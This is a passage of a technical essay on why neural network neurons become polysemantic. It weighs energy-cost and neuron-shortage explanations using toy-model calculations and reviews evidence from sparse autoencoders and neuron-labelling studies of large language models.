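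There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of sources, and each pair has a 1/m chance of colliding on the same neuron and a one-half chance of having opposite signs, so about d²/(4m) neurons should end up with two sources. The experiments used 256 sources and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of shared neurons followed this formula fairly closely. It predicts 64 shared neurons in the narrowest layer and four in the widest. If the narrowest layer represents every source, it also has 64 idle neurons, enough to separate all the pairs. With 256 sources, the expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when there are more than about 16,000 neurons.

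The shared and separate codes are equally good on these inputs because they have the same error and activity. The read-out penalty that separates categories in the energy account also disappears, because the ReLU read-out can distinguish the sources with directions of length one.

A reader commented under the post that the result probably depends on sources never being active together, and predicted much less sharing if they sometimes were. The reply was that most unrelated pairs rarely coincide in practice, but that the idea was worth testing. A small calculation suggests that the reader is right about which code is best, but that training may not reach it. Suppose two independent binary sources share one neuron with opposite signs, and one of them turns by a small angle θ towards an idle neuron. The average absolute activity rises by about pθ, while the error falls by only about 2p²θ².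 Small turns therefore increase the loss, although moving the source completely would reduce it whenever γ is below 1. The turn has to exceed roughly γ/(2p) radians before the loss falls below its starting value, so sparser sources are harder to separate.

A penalty on squared activity would not create this barrier, because the penalty would also grow with θ². If the penalty were weak enough, the pair would drift apart, but the force separating them would shrink with p².

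The convexity result of Dorrell and colleagues does not rule out such traps. The problem is convex in the similarity matrix but not in the neurons' activities, and gradient descent adjusts weights. Training may therefore be unable to get from a shared code to a separate one.

It is unclear how often chance sharing happens outside this model. Ordinary training rarely penalizes absolute activity, though Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as such a penalty. Consistent with this, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training on noisy inputs added three implicit terms to the loss and made neurons fire sparsely and specialise.

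A bigger limitation is that the model's neurons can have negative activity. A neuron with a ReLU can't represent one source with positive activity and another with negative activity without a large constant. The post suggests that two sources could share a neuron if they never occur in the same context, since the rest of the layer could then show which is active. This kind of sharing seems more relevant to language model neurons, but the experiments did not test it.

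### Coincidences missing from the data

The energy account's exact condition depends on which combinations of extreme values appear in the dataset. In a finite sample, independent sparse sources may never be active together. If each source is active with probability p, two independent sources are active together Np² times on average among N inputs. For p = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs, the average is one, and there is a 37% chance that the two are never active together. For p = 0.001, reaching an average of one takes a million inputs. With 1,000 such sources, about 184,000 of the 499,500 pairs would never be active together in those million inputs.

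The effect of a missing coincidence depends on the kind of source. For sources that are zero or positive, it removes the energy penalty for mixing with the same sign, but it doesn't make mixing better than separation, and the read-out weights still favour separate neurons.

When sources can be positive or negative, however, a handful of inputs can determine whether mixing them saves energy. Suppose each source is usually 0 but takes the value a or −a with a total probability of 0.01. Two dedicated neurons each need a constant of a, for a total energy of 2.02a². If the sources are never active together in the data, a code rotated by 45 degrees needs constants of only 0.71a, and its energy is 1.02a², about half as much. If the data contain even one example of each combination of extremes, the rotated code's constants double and its energy rises to about 4.02a², about twice that of the dedicated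 neurons.

This reversal matters mostly for affine encodings. A ReLU network can avoid nearly all of this energy by using separate neurons for the positive and negative parts of a source. The reversal also assumes exact recovery. If recovery doesn't have to be exact, a network may ignore a rare combination even if it appears.

Rare combinations seem to matter more in some trained networks than in others. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step, to track an animal's position and its distance and direction from a reward. The reward's position was random in some simulated rooms and one of two fixed places in the rest. Position and reward stayed in separate neurons until every room used the fixed places, so a minority of inputs was enough to keep them separate. In another experiment, ReLU networks learned to imitate the activity of other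 networks. Making extreme combinations rarer in the training data made neurons more mixed, though more slowly than removing those combinations entirely.

### What a polysemantic neuron shows about shortage

For independent sources, sparsity and shortage have different effects:

| | Enough neurons | Too few neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense sources | An energy penalty strongly favours one source per neuron | Some sources keep a neuron or dimension each, and the rest drop out |
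| Sparse sources | The preference for separate neurons is weak, and chance can leave two sources on one neuron | Sharing has a lower error than dropping if the read-out has a ReLU, but not if it is affine |

Sharing neurons benefits the network only in the bottom right cell. But without an energy penalty, a rotated code can produce polysemantic neurons in any of the four cells, so a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that the network has too few.

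Sparsity is also a poor guide to why neurons are shared. Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and suggest that this is because higher-level sources are rarer. A shortage of neurons could explain this pattern, since sparser sources are easier to pack together, but so could chance, since rare sources seldom coincide and so there is little pressure to separate them.

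Some neurons may look polysemantic without mixing sources. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), this can happen in language models when the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to both riverbanks and savings banks might simply track the word "bank". A neuron can also look mixed because the researcher left out a source. In a simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron followed only one object. When the analysis included only two of the objects, the neurons for the third looked mixed.

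Changing the width of the layer would be more informative than inspecting its neurons. In the toy models, independent sources no longer need to share once there are as many neurons as sources. Chance sharing falls only in proportion to 1/m, so it should persist in much wider layers. If a network's sources are known, their capacities can also be used as a test. In the narrowest layer of the chance-sharing experiments, the predicted capacities add up to 192 out of a possible 256, so a quarter of the layer's capacity is unused. The most direct evidence of a shortage would come from reading more independent sources from a layer than it has neurons.

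## What happens when energy costs and a shortage of neurons act together?

No paper on either side combines a penalty on activity, non-negative firing and a shortage of neurons, so we have to work out their joint effect with small calculations. Some trained networks meet some of these conditions and provide a partial check on the results.

### The cost of a standing rate

The simplest shared code, h = f₁ − f₂, needs a constant of 1 when firing can't be negative, so the neuron has a standing rate of 1 even when neither source is active. For independent binary sources, its activity is 2 with probability p(1 − p), 0 with the same probability, and otherwise 1. Its energy is therefore

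1 + 2p(1 − p),

while a neuron dedicated to one source uses p.

Let β be the price of a unit of activity energy, measured against squared error, and fix the size of the encoding so that the neuron can't save energy simply by shrinking its activity. Sharing then has a total cost of 2p² + β(1 + 2p − 2p²). Dedicating the neuron to the first source and reading the second as absent costs p + βp. Sharing is cheaper only when

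β < (p − 2p²)/(1 + p − 2p²),

which is 0.074 at p = 0.1 and 0.0097 at p = 0.01. (Guessing the dropped source's mean lowers these limits slightly, to 0.065 and 0.0096.) A dedicated neuron, on the other hand, is worth its energy up to a price of about 1, because it spends βp to remove an error of p.

Sparsity now makes sharing harder. In the toy models, rarer sources share a neuron more easily because they seldom coincide. Here the standing rate adds a penalty of about β however rare the sources are, while carrying the second source reduces the error by only about p. The largest β that allows sharing peaks at 1/9, when p = 1/4, and falls towards zero as the sources become rarer. For sparse sources, the neuron carries only one source at any β between 1/9 and about 1, as the energy account predicts.

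A penalty on absolute activity leads to nearly the same result, since the shared neuron's average activity is 1 and the dedicated neuron's is p. When there are plenty of neurons, that penalty does not distinguish mixed codes from separate ones.

The neuron still needs a constant if it has a ReLU. Without the constant, it would output zero whenever only the second source was on. A second neuron could carry the negative part of f₁ − f₂, but then each source would in effect have its own neuron, which the shortage of neurons rules out.

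### Sharing without a standing rate

A layer can avoid constants if every source raises the activity of some neurons and lowers none. Its neurons are then inactive when no source is active. However, the sources' directions can no longer point away from each other, so the ReLU in the read-out can remove less of the interference between sources.

Suppose the sources are graded, only one is active at a time, and the read-out must be exact. The read-out of source i is ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ), where the read-out direction vᵢ may have negative entries. For this to be right at arbitrarily small values of the source, bᵢ must be zero and vᵢ·wᵢ must be 1. For it to be zero when another source j is active, vᵢ·wⱼ must be zero or negative. So there must be a flat boundary through the origin with wᵢ on one side and every other source's direction on the opposite side or on the boundary itself.

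Such a boundary exists exactly when wᵢ is not a sum of positive multiples of the other directions. Drawn as rays from the origin, the directions span a cone, and every source's direction must be an edge of that cone. A cone in the plane has two edges, so two non-negative neurons can carry only two graded sources in this way. If activity could be negative, two neurons could carry four sources, in two pairs with opposite directions.

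Three neurons are less restrictive, because a cone in three dimensions can have any number of edges, like a pyramid whose base has many corners. These four directions are all edges:

- A = (0.7, 0.3, 0)
- B = (0.3, 0.7, 0)
- C = (0, 0.3, 0.7)
- D = (0.3, 0, 0.7)

For example, the read-out direction (1.75, −0.75, −0.75) gives 1 for A, 0 for B and D, and −0.75 for C, which the ReLU turns into 0.

When several sources are active, the best such read-out still separates most of them. It makes errors only when A and C are on together, or when B and D are. Some of these errors are unavoidable. For example, A at 0.75 with C at 1 produces the same activity as B at 0.75 with D at 1, so no read-out can tell the two apart. The code is a version of the toy model's two opposite pairs, with a third neuron replacing the standing rates.

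The energy comparison scales all four directions to length one. For binary sources, the layer then uses 4p + 5.2p², while four dedicated neurons would use 4p. The extra 5.2p² comes entirely from inputs with more than one active source. With only three neurons, the alternative to sharing is to dedicate one neuron to each of three sources and drop the fourth. The table gives the penalty per unit of energy below which sharing has a lower total loss than dropping a source, with no penalty on weights.

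| Probability active | Two sources on one neuron, with a standing rate | Four sources on three neurons, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.92 |

As sources become rarer, the limit falls towards 0 in one column and rises towards 1 in the other. An energy penalty therefore rules out sharing among sparse sources only when that sharing depends on a standing rate.

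The non-negative code also needs large read-out weights, because its directions are crowded into a narrow cone and are hard to tell apart. The squared weights are about 2.4 each for A and B and 4.3 each for C and D, or 13.5 in total, compared with 3 for three dedicated neurons. If each unit of squared read-out weight adds a penalty of λ, then at p = 0.01 and with no energy penalty, sharing is better than dropping a source only when λ is below about 0.0009. A dedicated neuron is worth keeping up to λ = 0.01. Between these two values, the layer should keep three sources and drop the fourth. Adding edges to the cone crowds the directions further and makes the weights larger.

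If the sources are binary, two neurons can exceed the limit of two and carry three sources as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), because the read-out can detect the third with ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). This fails for graded sources, since the third source at half strength gives (0.5, 0.5) and reads as zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their sources to 0 and 1 for a related reason, because a read-out with a negative bias can't reliably detect very small values. Even with binary sources, the first two being active together produces the same activity as the third alone.

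### ReLU neurons in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained two toy models whose compressed layer has a ReLU. Neither model has an energy penalty on activity, so they test only the effect of non-negative neurons when neurons are scarce.

The first model had ten sources of decreasing importance and five neurons, and had to reproduce its input. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the one with the lowest loss:

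| Probability active | What the five neurons carry |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | Five sources, one per neuron |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Three sources with a neuron each, and three sharing two neurons |
| 0.15 | Two sources with a neuron each, and five sharing three neurons |
| 0.12 | One source with its own neuron, and six sharing four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | Eight sources sharing all five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | Each source on a pair of neurons |

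Sources still shared neurons in the layer with a ReLU, but many lined up with single neurons or small sets of neurons, whereas the layer without a ReLU had arbitrary axes.

In the second row, one of the three sharing sources excites both neurons. The other two point in opposite directions, so each excites one neuron and inhibits the other. After the ReLU, the three sources produce activity along (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first direction lies between the other two, so it is not an edge of the cone, and the read-out can't be exact for graded sources even when only one is active. Training still produced this code because a small error on three sources added less to the loss than dropping one of them. The cone condition applies to exact read-out, so a network that minimises squared error can violate it.

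The code in the last row does satisfy the condition. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of the ten sources can have its own pair. A read-out that adds the activity of a source's two neurons and subtracts that of the other three gives zero or less when any other pair is active instead. With directions of length one, a single active source uses as much energy as it would on a dedicated neuron, but the squared read-out weights total 2.5 times as much.

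This model had a flaw that matters for the energy account. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero and made the ReLU irrelevant. Without biases but with enough sources, the network imitated a bias by averaging over many sources. In both cases the neurons had a standing rate, which this model does not penalize. Any penalty on energy use would discourage that solution, and the calculation for one neuron suggests that it would do so most strongly for sparse sources.

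In the second model, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute value of each of 100 sources, which could be positive or negative. This task needs the ReLU. Without sharing, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for the positive side and one for the negative, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 sources. Every neuron served one source when sources were always active and also at p = 0.3. A few slightly mixed neurons appeared at p = 0.1. At p = 0.03 a small group of heavily mixed neurons carried the less important sources, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was heavily mixed. At intermediate values of p, many neurons had a large weight for one source and small weights for others, so someone who looked only at their strongest responses would think each served a single source.

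*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss* gives a clearer example of sharing without a standing rate. Its 50 neurons learned to serve all 100 sources. The network had no hidden biases, so its neurons were inactive when no source was active. Each source had weights of about 0.34 on its own few neurons and about −0.02 on the rest. To check that the set of neurons identified the source, the researchers moved one source's activity onto another source's neurons. The read-out then indicated the second source in every case they tried. The sharing depended on the fourth-power loss, but it shows that training can find codes made of overlapping, almost entirely non-negative directions.

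What happens when activity does have a price? Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on absolute activity easily removes superposition from their toy models, at the cost of a higher loss. They interpret the penalty as removing sources below some threshold of importance. The two-source example gives the same result. Let activity be negative if necessary, and let the second source have importance I, at most 1, while the first has importance 1. Adding the second source to the dimension reduces the total cost only when

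β < (I − (1 + I)p)/(1 − 2p),

which is close to I for sparse sources. A price of 0.3 would therefore remove sources less than about a third as important as the leading one, but two equally important sources would continue to share until the price reached 1. Without standing rates, an activity price selects mainly by importance.

In a preliminary comparison, Elhage and colleagues found that sharing reduced the loss less per unit of firing than dedicated dimensions did, but the gap narrowed as sources became sparser. The last column of the energy table has the same pattern. In both comparisons, sharing does slightly worse because sources are sometimes active at the same time, and its advantage is that it uses fewer neurons. If a network were penalized only for firing and could add silent neurons without penalty, it would have no reason to share.

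### A price on weights

The clearest experiment in which a penalty makes a layer drop sources instead of sharing neurons among them penalizes the weights. Liu and colleagues trained the toy model with 1,000 sources and 10 to 100 dimensions while varying the weight decay. They included negative weight decay, which pushed the length of each source's direction towards one. The lengths clustered near zero and near one, so the number of directions longer than one half gave the number of sources the layer kept.

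The layer kept nearly all the sources when weight decay was small or negative, but when it was large, the layer kept only the most frequent ones, in a number comparable to its dimensions. This held whether the sources were equally frequent or very unequal in frequency. In larger models with 10,240 sources, a decay of 0.1 was enough to bring the number kept close to the number of dimensions. Of the values tried in the smaller models, those around 0.5 came closest to giving the m most frequent sources a dimension each and dropping the rest. Stronger decay removed even sources that would have fitted without overlap.

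The narrow layers of Guo and colleagues dropped some sources without weight decay, so dropped sources alone would not have shown that weight decay had an effect. Those layers still kept more sources than they had dimensions. Liu and colleagues could remove this surplus by changing one training setting while keeping the data and width the same. Removing it raised the loss, so at the same width, the models with more sharing performed better.

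A simple calculation shows why a weight price removes rare sources. Suppose a source has a dimension to itself, a mean squared value of q, and a direction with squared length s. The tied read-out returns s times the true value, so with a price λ on squared weights the cost is

q(1 − s)² + λs.

The best s is 1 − λ/(2q), and the source drops out once λ exceeds 2q, so rare sources, which have a small q, drop out first. With a penalty β on activity in place of λ, the loss would be q(1 − s)² + βqs, and q would cancel from the comparison. A rare source is seldom active, so its energy use falls in proportion to its usefulness. The penalty on its weights does not fall in the same way, because the weights are present even when the source is inactive.

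The calculation is only a guide to the experiment, because Liu and colleagues applied weight decay through the optimizer AdamW, where it is not equivalent to a penalty in the loss. Their hidden layer also has no ReLU. The surviving sources had separate dimensions, but nothing aligned those dimensions with neurons. The experiment therefore supports the energy account's prediction that an energy cost can make surplus sources drop out when neurons are short, but it doesn't test the prediction that each surviving source has its own neuron.

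### Single-source neurons at the same loss

The starting point of training can also change which code a network ends up with. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed only this starting point. A fixed random projection compressed 512 sparse sources, of which eight were active at once on average, into 64 numbers. Their network had to recover the sources from these numbers using one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear read-out. They counted a neuron as single-source if its response to one source made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all of them.

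With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different codes. Low learning rates left many neurons responding to a large share of the sources. In the network trained at the highest rate, 503 of the 512 sources had exactly one single-source neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were close to single-source. The single-source neurons had negative biases and the mixed ones had positive biases.

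Jermyn and colleagues then started every bias at about −1. All the neurons were silent at first, so the network could not learn until a small decay moved the biases back towards zero. They switched this decay off for the second half of training so that the final networks minimised the ordinary loss. Starting with negative biases produced mostly single-source neurons at every learning rate. A negative bias, the opposite of a standing rate, keeps a neuron silent until its input is strong enough, which filters out interference from the compressed input. A penalty on absolute activity produced about as many single-source neurons at best, but recovery got worse if the penalty was too strong, and the neurons stayed mixed if it was too weak.

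The results are harder to interpret when neurons are scarce. With 16 to 128 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had the same loss as those that started with biases near zero. Their loss was slightly higher with 256, 384 and 512 neurons, and lower with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues state at one point that single-source neurons don't increase the loss even when sources outnumber neurons, but the loss was slightly higher in the middle range. They tentatively suggest that mixing sources is how a network compensates for having too few neurons.

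Single-source neurons probably add so little error here because the read-out is linear. As in the earlier examples without a ReLU on the output, sharing neurons can at best match dropping sources on squared error, and the starting biases can affect which solution the network learns. With a ReLU on the output and sparse sources, sharing would have lower error, so these experiments don't show that single-source neurons would add little error in that case.

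Density also had the opposite effect from the one in Elhage and colleagues' models. Neurons became more mixed as sources became more frequent, starting at around p = 1/32, and almost no single-source neurons were left at p = 1/4. At that density, an average input had 128 active sources, twice the 64 numbers the network received. The bottleneck here is the input, which no longer contains enough information to separate the sources, and adding neurons can't restore that information.

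Even the most successful networks kept about as many mixed neurons as inputs (65 for 64 inputs, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). Together, the mixed neurons computed a rough linear estimate of all the sources, which adjusted the output of the single-source neurons.

### Noise can favour either code

All the energy comparisons so far assume that neurons are perfectly reliable. Dorrell and colleagues list noise among the biological effects their theory leaves out, and including it could change the result in either direction.

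If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², a reading with weights v has noise variance σ²‖v‖². For an affine read-out, the noise therefore adds exactly σ² times the squared read-out weights to the error, just as the penalty λ does with its own coefficient. In the code with four sources on three neurons, the readings before the ReLU have 2.4 or 4.3 times the noise variance of a dedicated neuron. This noise favours dedicated neurons and strengthens the case for dropping the surplus sources.

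But noise can also favour neurons that respond to combinations of sources. With ten colours and ten shapes, the earlier network that sees coloured shapes needs 20 neurons for a separate code, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire at a rate of 1 for any object. A code with a neuron for every pairing needs 100 neurons, but only one fires, at the same rate, so it uses half the energy. A red circle and a red square are equally far apart in both codes, since changing the shape turns one neuron off and another on. With the same noise in every neuron, the risk of confusing these two objects is therefore the same. For the same overall risk of error, the saving is slightly less than half, because all 99 other objects are this close to the right one in the pairing code, compared with 18 in the separate code.

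This is consistent with the theorems that favour one source per neuron, because almost every assumption is different. Those theorems have no noise and require an affine read-out of each source, whereas here the decoder must compare whole patterns of noisy activity. An affine read-out of "red" from the pairing code would sum ten neurons and have ten times the noise variance of a single colour neuron. The response to a pairing is also a non-linear function of colour and shape, while the codes in the theorems are affine. Dorrell and colleagues note that earlier theories in neuroscience favoured non-linear mixing for a different reason: it lets a linear read-out compute non-linear functions of the sources. For example, a neuron for "red circle" makes it easy to respond to red circles alone.

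The pairing code also needs far more neurons. With a third attribute that has ten values, it would use a third of the energy of the separate code but 1,000 neurons instead of 30. A layer that is already short of neurons therefore can't adopt it in full.

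## Which regime describes large language models?

Current evidence suggests that language models mostly share directions among sources instead of dropping the surplus, though some sources may still have their own neurons. The strength of this evidence depends on the part of the network. The axes of the output layer and the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so measurements there can show only whether sources' directions overlap. Testing whether a source has its own neuron requires looking at the MLP layers.

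### Tokens in the output layer

At its last step, a language model turns a vector into a probability for every token. It takes the inner product of the vector with one direction per token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If tokens count as sources, they far outnumber the vector's dimensions. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, while the vectors have only a few thousand dimensions.

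Liu and colleagues measured the token directions in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In their toy model, a dropped source has a direction of almost zero length. No token in the language models had a direction that short, and the average length hardly depended on the model's size. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models represent every token, using far more directions than they have dimensions.

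The lengths alone don't quite establish this, because a softmax needs non-zero directions for another reason. A token with a direction of length zero would always score zero, but a rare token should usually score well below the others. The model therefore has to give it a direction only to keep it improbable, even if the model can't predict when that token should come next. Liu and colleagues suggest that this pressure may be one reason why language models have so much overlap. Two rare tokens could also have nearly the same direction, which you couldn't detect from their lengths. So the output layer doesn't drop tokens the way the toy model does, but some tokens may still be hard to tell apart.

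After scaling all token directions to length one, Liu and colleagues found an average squared overlap of roughly 1/m, where m is the width, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. This shows that token directions spread over the whole space, but an untrained random matrix would give about the same average, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m.

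The loss is a better test, because it should fall at different rates with width under sharing and dropping. Liu and colleagues calculate that when overlaps are small, the loss from sharing grows with the squared overlap, so it should fall as 1/m, halving when the width m doubles. Under dropping, the loss falls more slowly. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to one over the token's rank. If a layer in the toy model kept only the m most frequent of 50,000 such tokens, doubling its width from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower the loss by only about 18%.

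Liu and colleagues ran the models on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/m^α + constant,

with the same C and α throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant absorbs whatever doesn't depend on width, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on it. Published scaling results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are a little below the predicted 1 but much closer to it than to the slow decline in the dropping example.

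This agreement does not establish the cause. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the loss due to limited width from the loss in the transformer layers that process the text. They argue that a well-proportioned model balances the two losses, so both would shrink at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory in which a 1/m law results from averaging over many noisy parameters that do the same job, although it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Developers have mostly scaled models beyond about 70 billion parameters by adding depth, so a law about width may matter less for the largest models.

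Treating tokens as sources is also a simplification. The model has to output tokens, but the concepts it uses to produce them could be more or less crowded. Liu and colleagues did not study why language models share directions.

Training speed might offer another test. Chen and colleagues trained a toy network on 1,024 sparse sources. When they compressed the sources into 512 dimensions or fewer, the loss in the middle of training fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, whatever the sources' frequencies. Without compression, the loss fell at a rate that depended on the frequencies and could be much slower. The compressed network also had a ReLU and biases, which the other network lacked. Chen and colleagues did not look for the pattern in language models.

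### Counting sources in the residual stream

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses internally, so researchers estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates each activity vector by a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned *dictionary*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the dictionary's entries, so only a few entries are active on any token. Researchers usually call the entries features, but it is not known whether each entry is a source in the model.

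Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Many dictionary entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Share dead | Live entries | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
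| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity.

Anthropic did not disclose the layer's width. Even if it were 20,000, the largest dictionary would have about 600 live entries per dimension. Such a ratio is consistent with the toy models. For 12 million sources with 300 active at once, the formula for the critical width, E log(d/E), gives about 3,200 dimensions, again up to an unknown constant factor.

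But we can't count the model's sources from the size of a dictionary, because the researchers choose that size before training. Training then divides the features it finds among the entries. The last column of the table shows this *feature splitting*. The single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary became eleven more specific entries in the largest, although the model had not changed.

The activity penalty can favor splitting a single variable into many dictionary entries. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary with entries for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. can reconstruct 3 a.m. by activating the midnight and 6 a.m. entries at 0.71 each, for a total activity of 1.41. Adding an entry for 3 a.m. lowers the total to 1. A large enough dictionary could therefore have entries for dozens of times of day, even though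 the layer holds only one variable and has no overlap.

Dictionaries can also miss sources. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept had a better than even chance of having an entry once its frequency in the training text reached slightly less than one over the number of live entries. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live entries. Templeton and colleagues do not estimate the total number of sources, but they think it may be orders of magnitude larger than the number they found.

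A concept without an entry may not need its own source. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to pick out New York City. The more a model builds concepts from reusable parts, the fewer sources it needs, just as a network with separate neurons for colour and shape doesn't need a neuron for every coloured shape. The number of concepts a model can represent therefore doesn't reliably indicate how far its sources outnumber its dimensions.

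A dictionary can also score well on the usual tests without having found the directions that the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Changing an entry's activity provides better evidence about that entry. When Templeton and colleagues held an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they raised an entry for programming errors, the model reported an error in code that had none. These directions affect what the model writes in ways that match their labels. But such experiments can't show that a direction is one source rather than a blend of related ones, and the bridge experiment used activity far outside the model's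 normal range.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to reduce the dependence on dictionary size by weighting entries by use. They take each entry's share pᵢ of the total activity and calculate

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which is 100 for a hundred equally used entries and close to 1 if a single entry accounts for nearly all the activity. In one MLP layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 active entries gave an F of 5,600. A figure in the same paper puts the layer's peak at 10,000, or 20 times its number of neurons as they count them.

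Weighting by use only partly corrects for splitting. On a small network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the activity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values of F only between networks analysed with the same settings. Their result doesn't establish the size of any shortage of neurons in Pythia-70M, but it makes a shortage likely, because splitting would have to inflate the count at least tenfold to create the appearance of one.

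### How many sources does an MLP neuron carry?

Every MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so dictionary entries learned from the residual stream could be copies of single neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested this by comparing a random sample of entries from their smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the entries, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had a language model explain 100 random entries and 100 random neurons, and its explanations predicted the activity of the entries much better than that of the neurons. Most of these entries evidently don't have their own neuron. They could still be built from single-source neurons with narrower meanings, for example if a San Francisco entry summed the activity of separate neurons for the city's landmarks.

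Large language models also have more neurons than residual-stream dimensions. LLaMA-2-70B has 28,672 MLP neurons in each of its 80 layers, or about 2.3 million in total. A source that matters at only one stage of processing needs neurons only at that stage, so different layers can use their neurons for different sources.

Several groups have tried to count the concepts that a neuron responds to. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, collected the text that most strongly activated each neuron. One language model proposed explanations, and another broke them into simple conditions. The researchers then clustered conditions with similar meanings and counted each cluster as one concept. Finally, they revised the explanations to better match the neuron's activity on new text.

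| Model | Average concepts per neuron | Correlation of predicted and actual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers of each model. All the averages are well above one, but the method probably overstates them. The language model that proposes explanations is told to keep every plausible cue, and the rewriting step never changes the number of clusters, so the fit to actual activity doesn't test the count. Many neurons could also have a single concept even when the average is 2.3.

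*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) illustrates how much the number of meanings found in a neuron depends on the procedure. Its method takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activity, sorts them into five clusters and has a language model label each cluster. OpenAI researchers had earlier marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but the method gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, almost every cluster got a label about units of time, and a human annotator agreed.

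The method always produces five labels for a neuron, even if they are poor, so the labels need to be tested. One test measures the chance that a text written to match a label activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does. A useless label scores 50%. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the average label scored 52% and the best of the five scored 71%. But picking the best of five raises the score by luck alone. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five labels borrowed from other neurons scored 65%, compared with 85% for the neurons' own labels. The evidence that neurons have several distinct meanings is therefore fairly good in GPT-2 XL and weak in Llama.

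Tests that start from a known concept avoid having to invent labels. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a classifier could detect a concept from the activity of just one neuron. In ordinary language models, classifiers often did poorly with one neuron and improved with more, which suggests that these models spread a concept over many neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, one neuron was often nearly enough. How language models use their neurons may therefore depend on their architecture. However, a neuron that detects one concept well could still respond to others that the test left out.

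If sources shared neurons mostly by chance, larger models should have more selective neurons, because chance collisions become rarer as layers widen. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) found the opposite. It sampled 1,000 neurons from models of each size and scored how selectively each neuron responded to its best-matching concept. These best scores stood out less from the other scores as the models grew. This counts against chance as the main explanation, but it doesn't prove that larger models have a worse shortage of neurons. Larger models may also represent finer concepts than the ones tested, so that a broad category such as a programming language no longer matches any single neuron.

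A neuron could also carry several sources by using a different range of activity for each. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined the neurons in a Llama model that responded most to categories such as news topics. Many responded to several categories, but each category tended to produce activity in its own range, with limited overlap. Such a code could work well for categories that never occur together, since a non-linear read-out can tell which range the activity falls in. The energy account does not cover this code because its read-out is affine. However, a neuron that tracked one graded property, such as how formal a text is, would also produce different ranges for different topics.

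### Words with several meanings

A neuron that tracks a single word can look mixed if that word has several meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much this distorts estimates of mixing. They took 407 words with several meanings from a corpus where human annotators had marked each word's meaning. They then compared MLP activity on pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and on pairs that shared a meaning but used different words.

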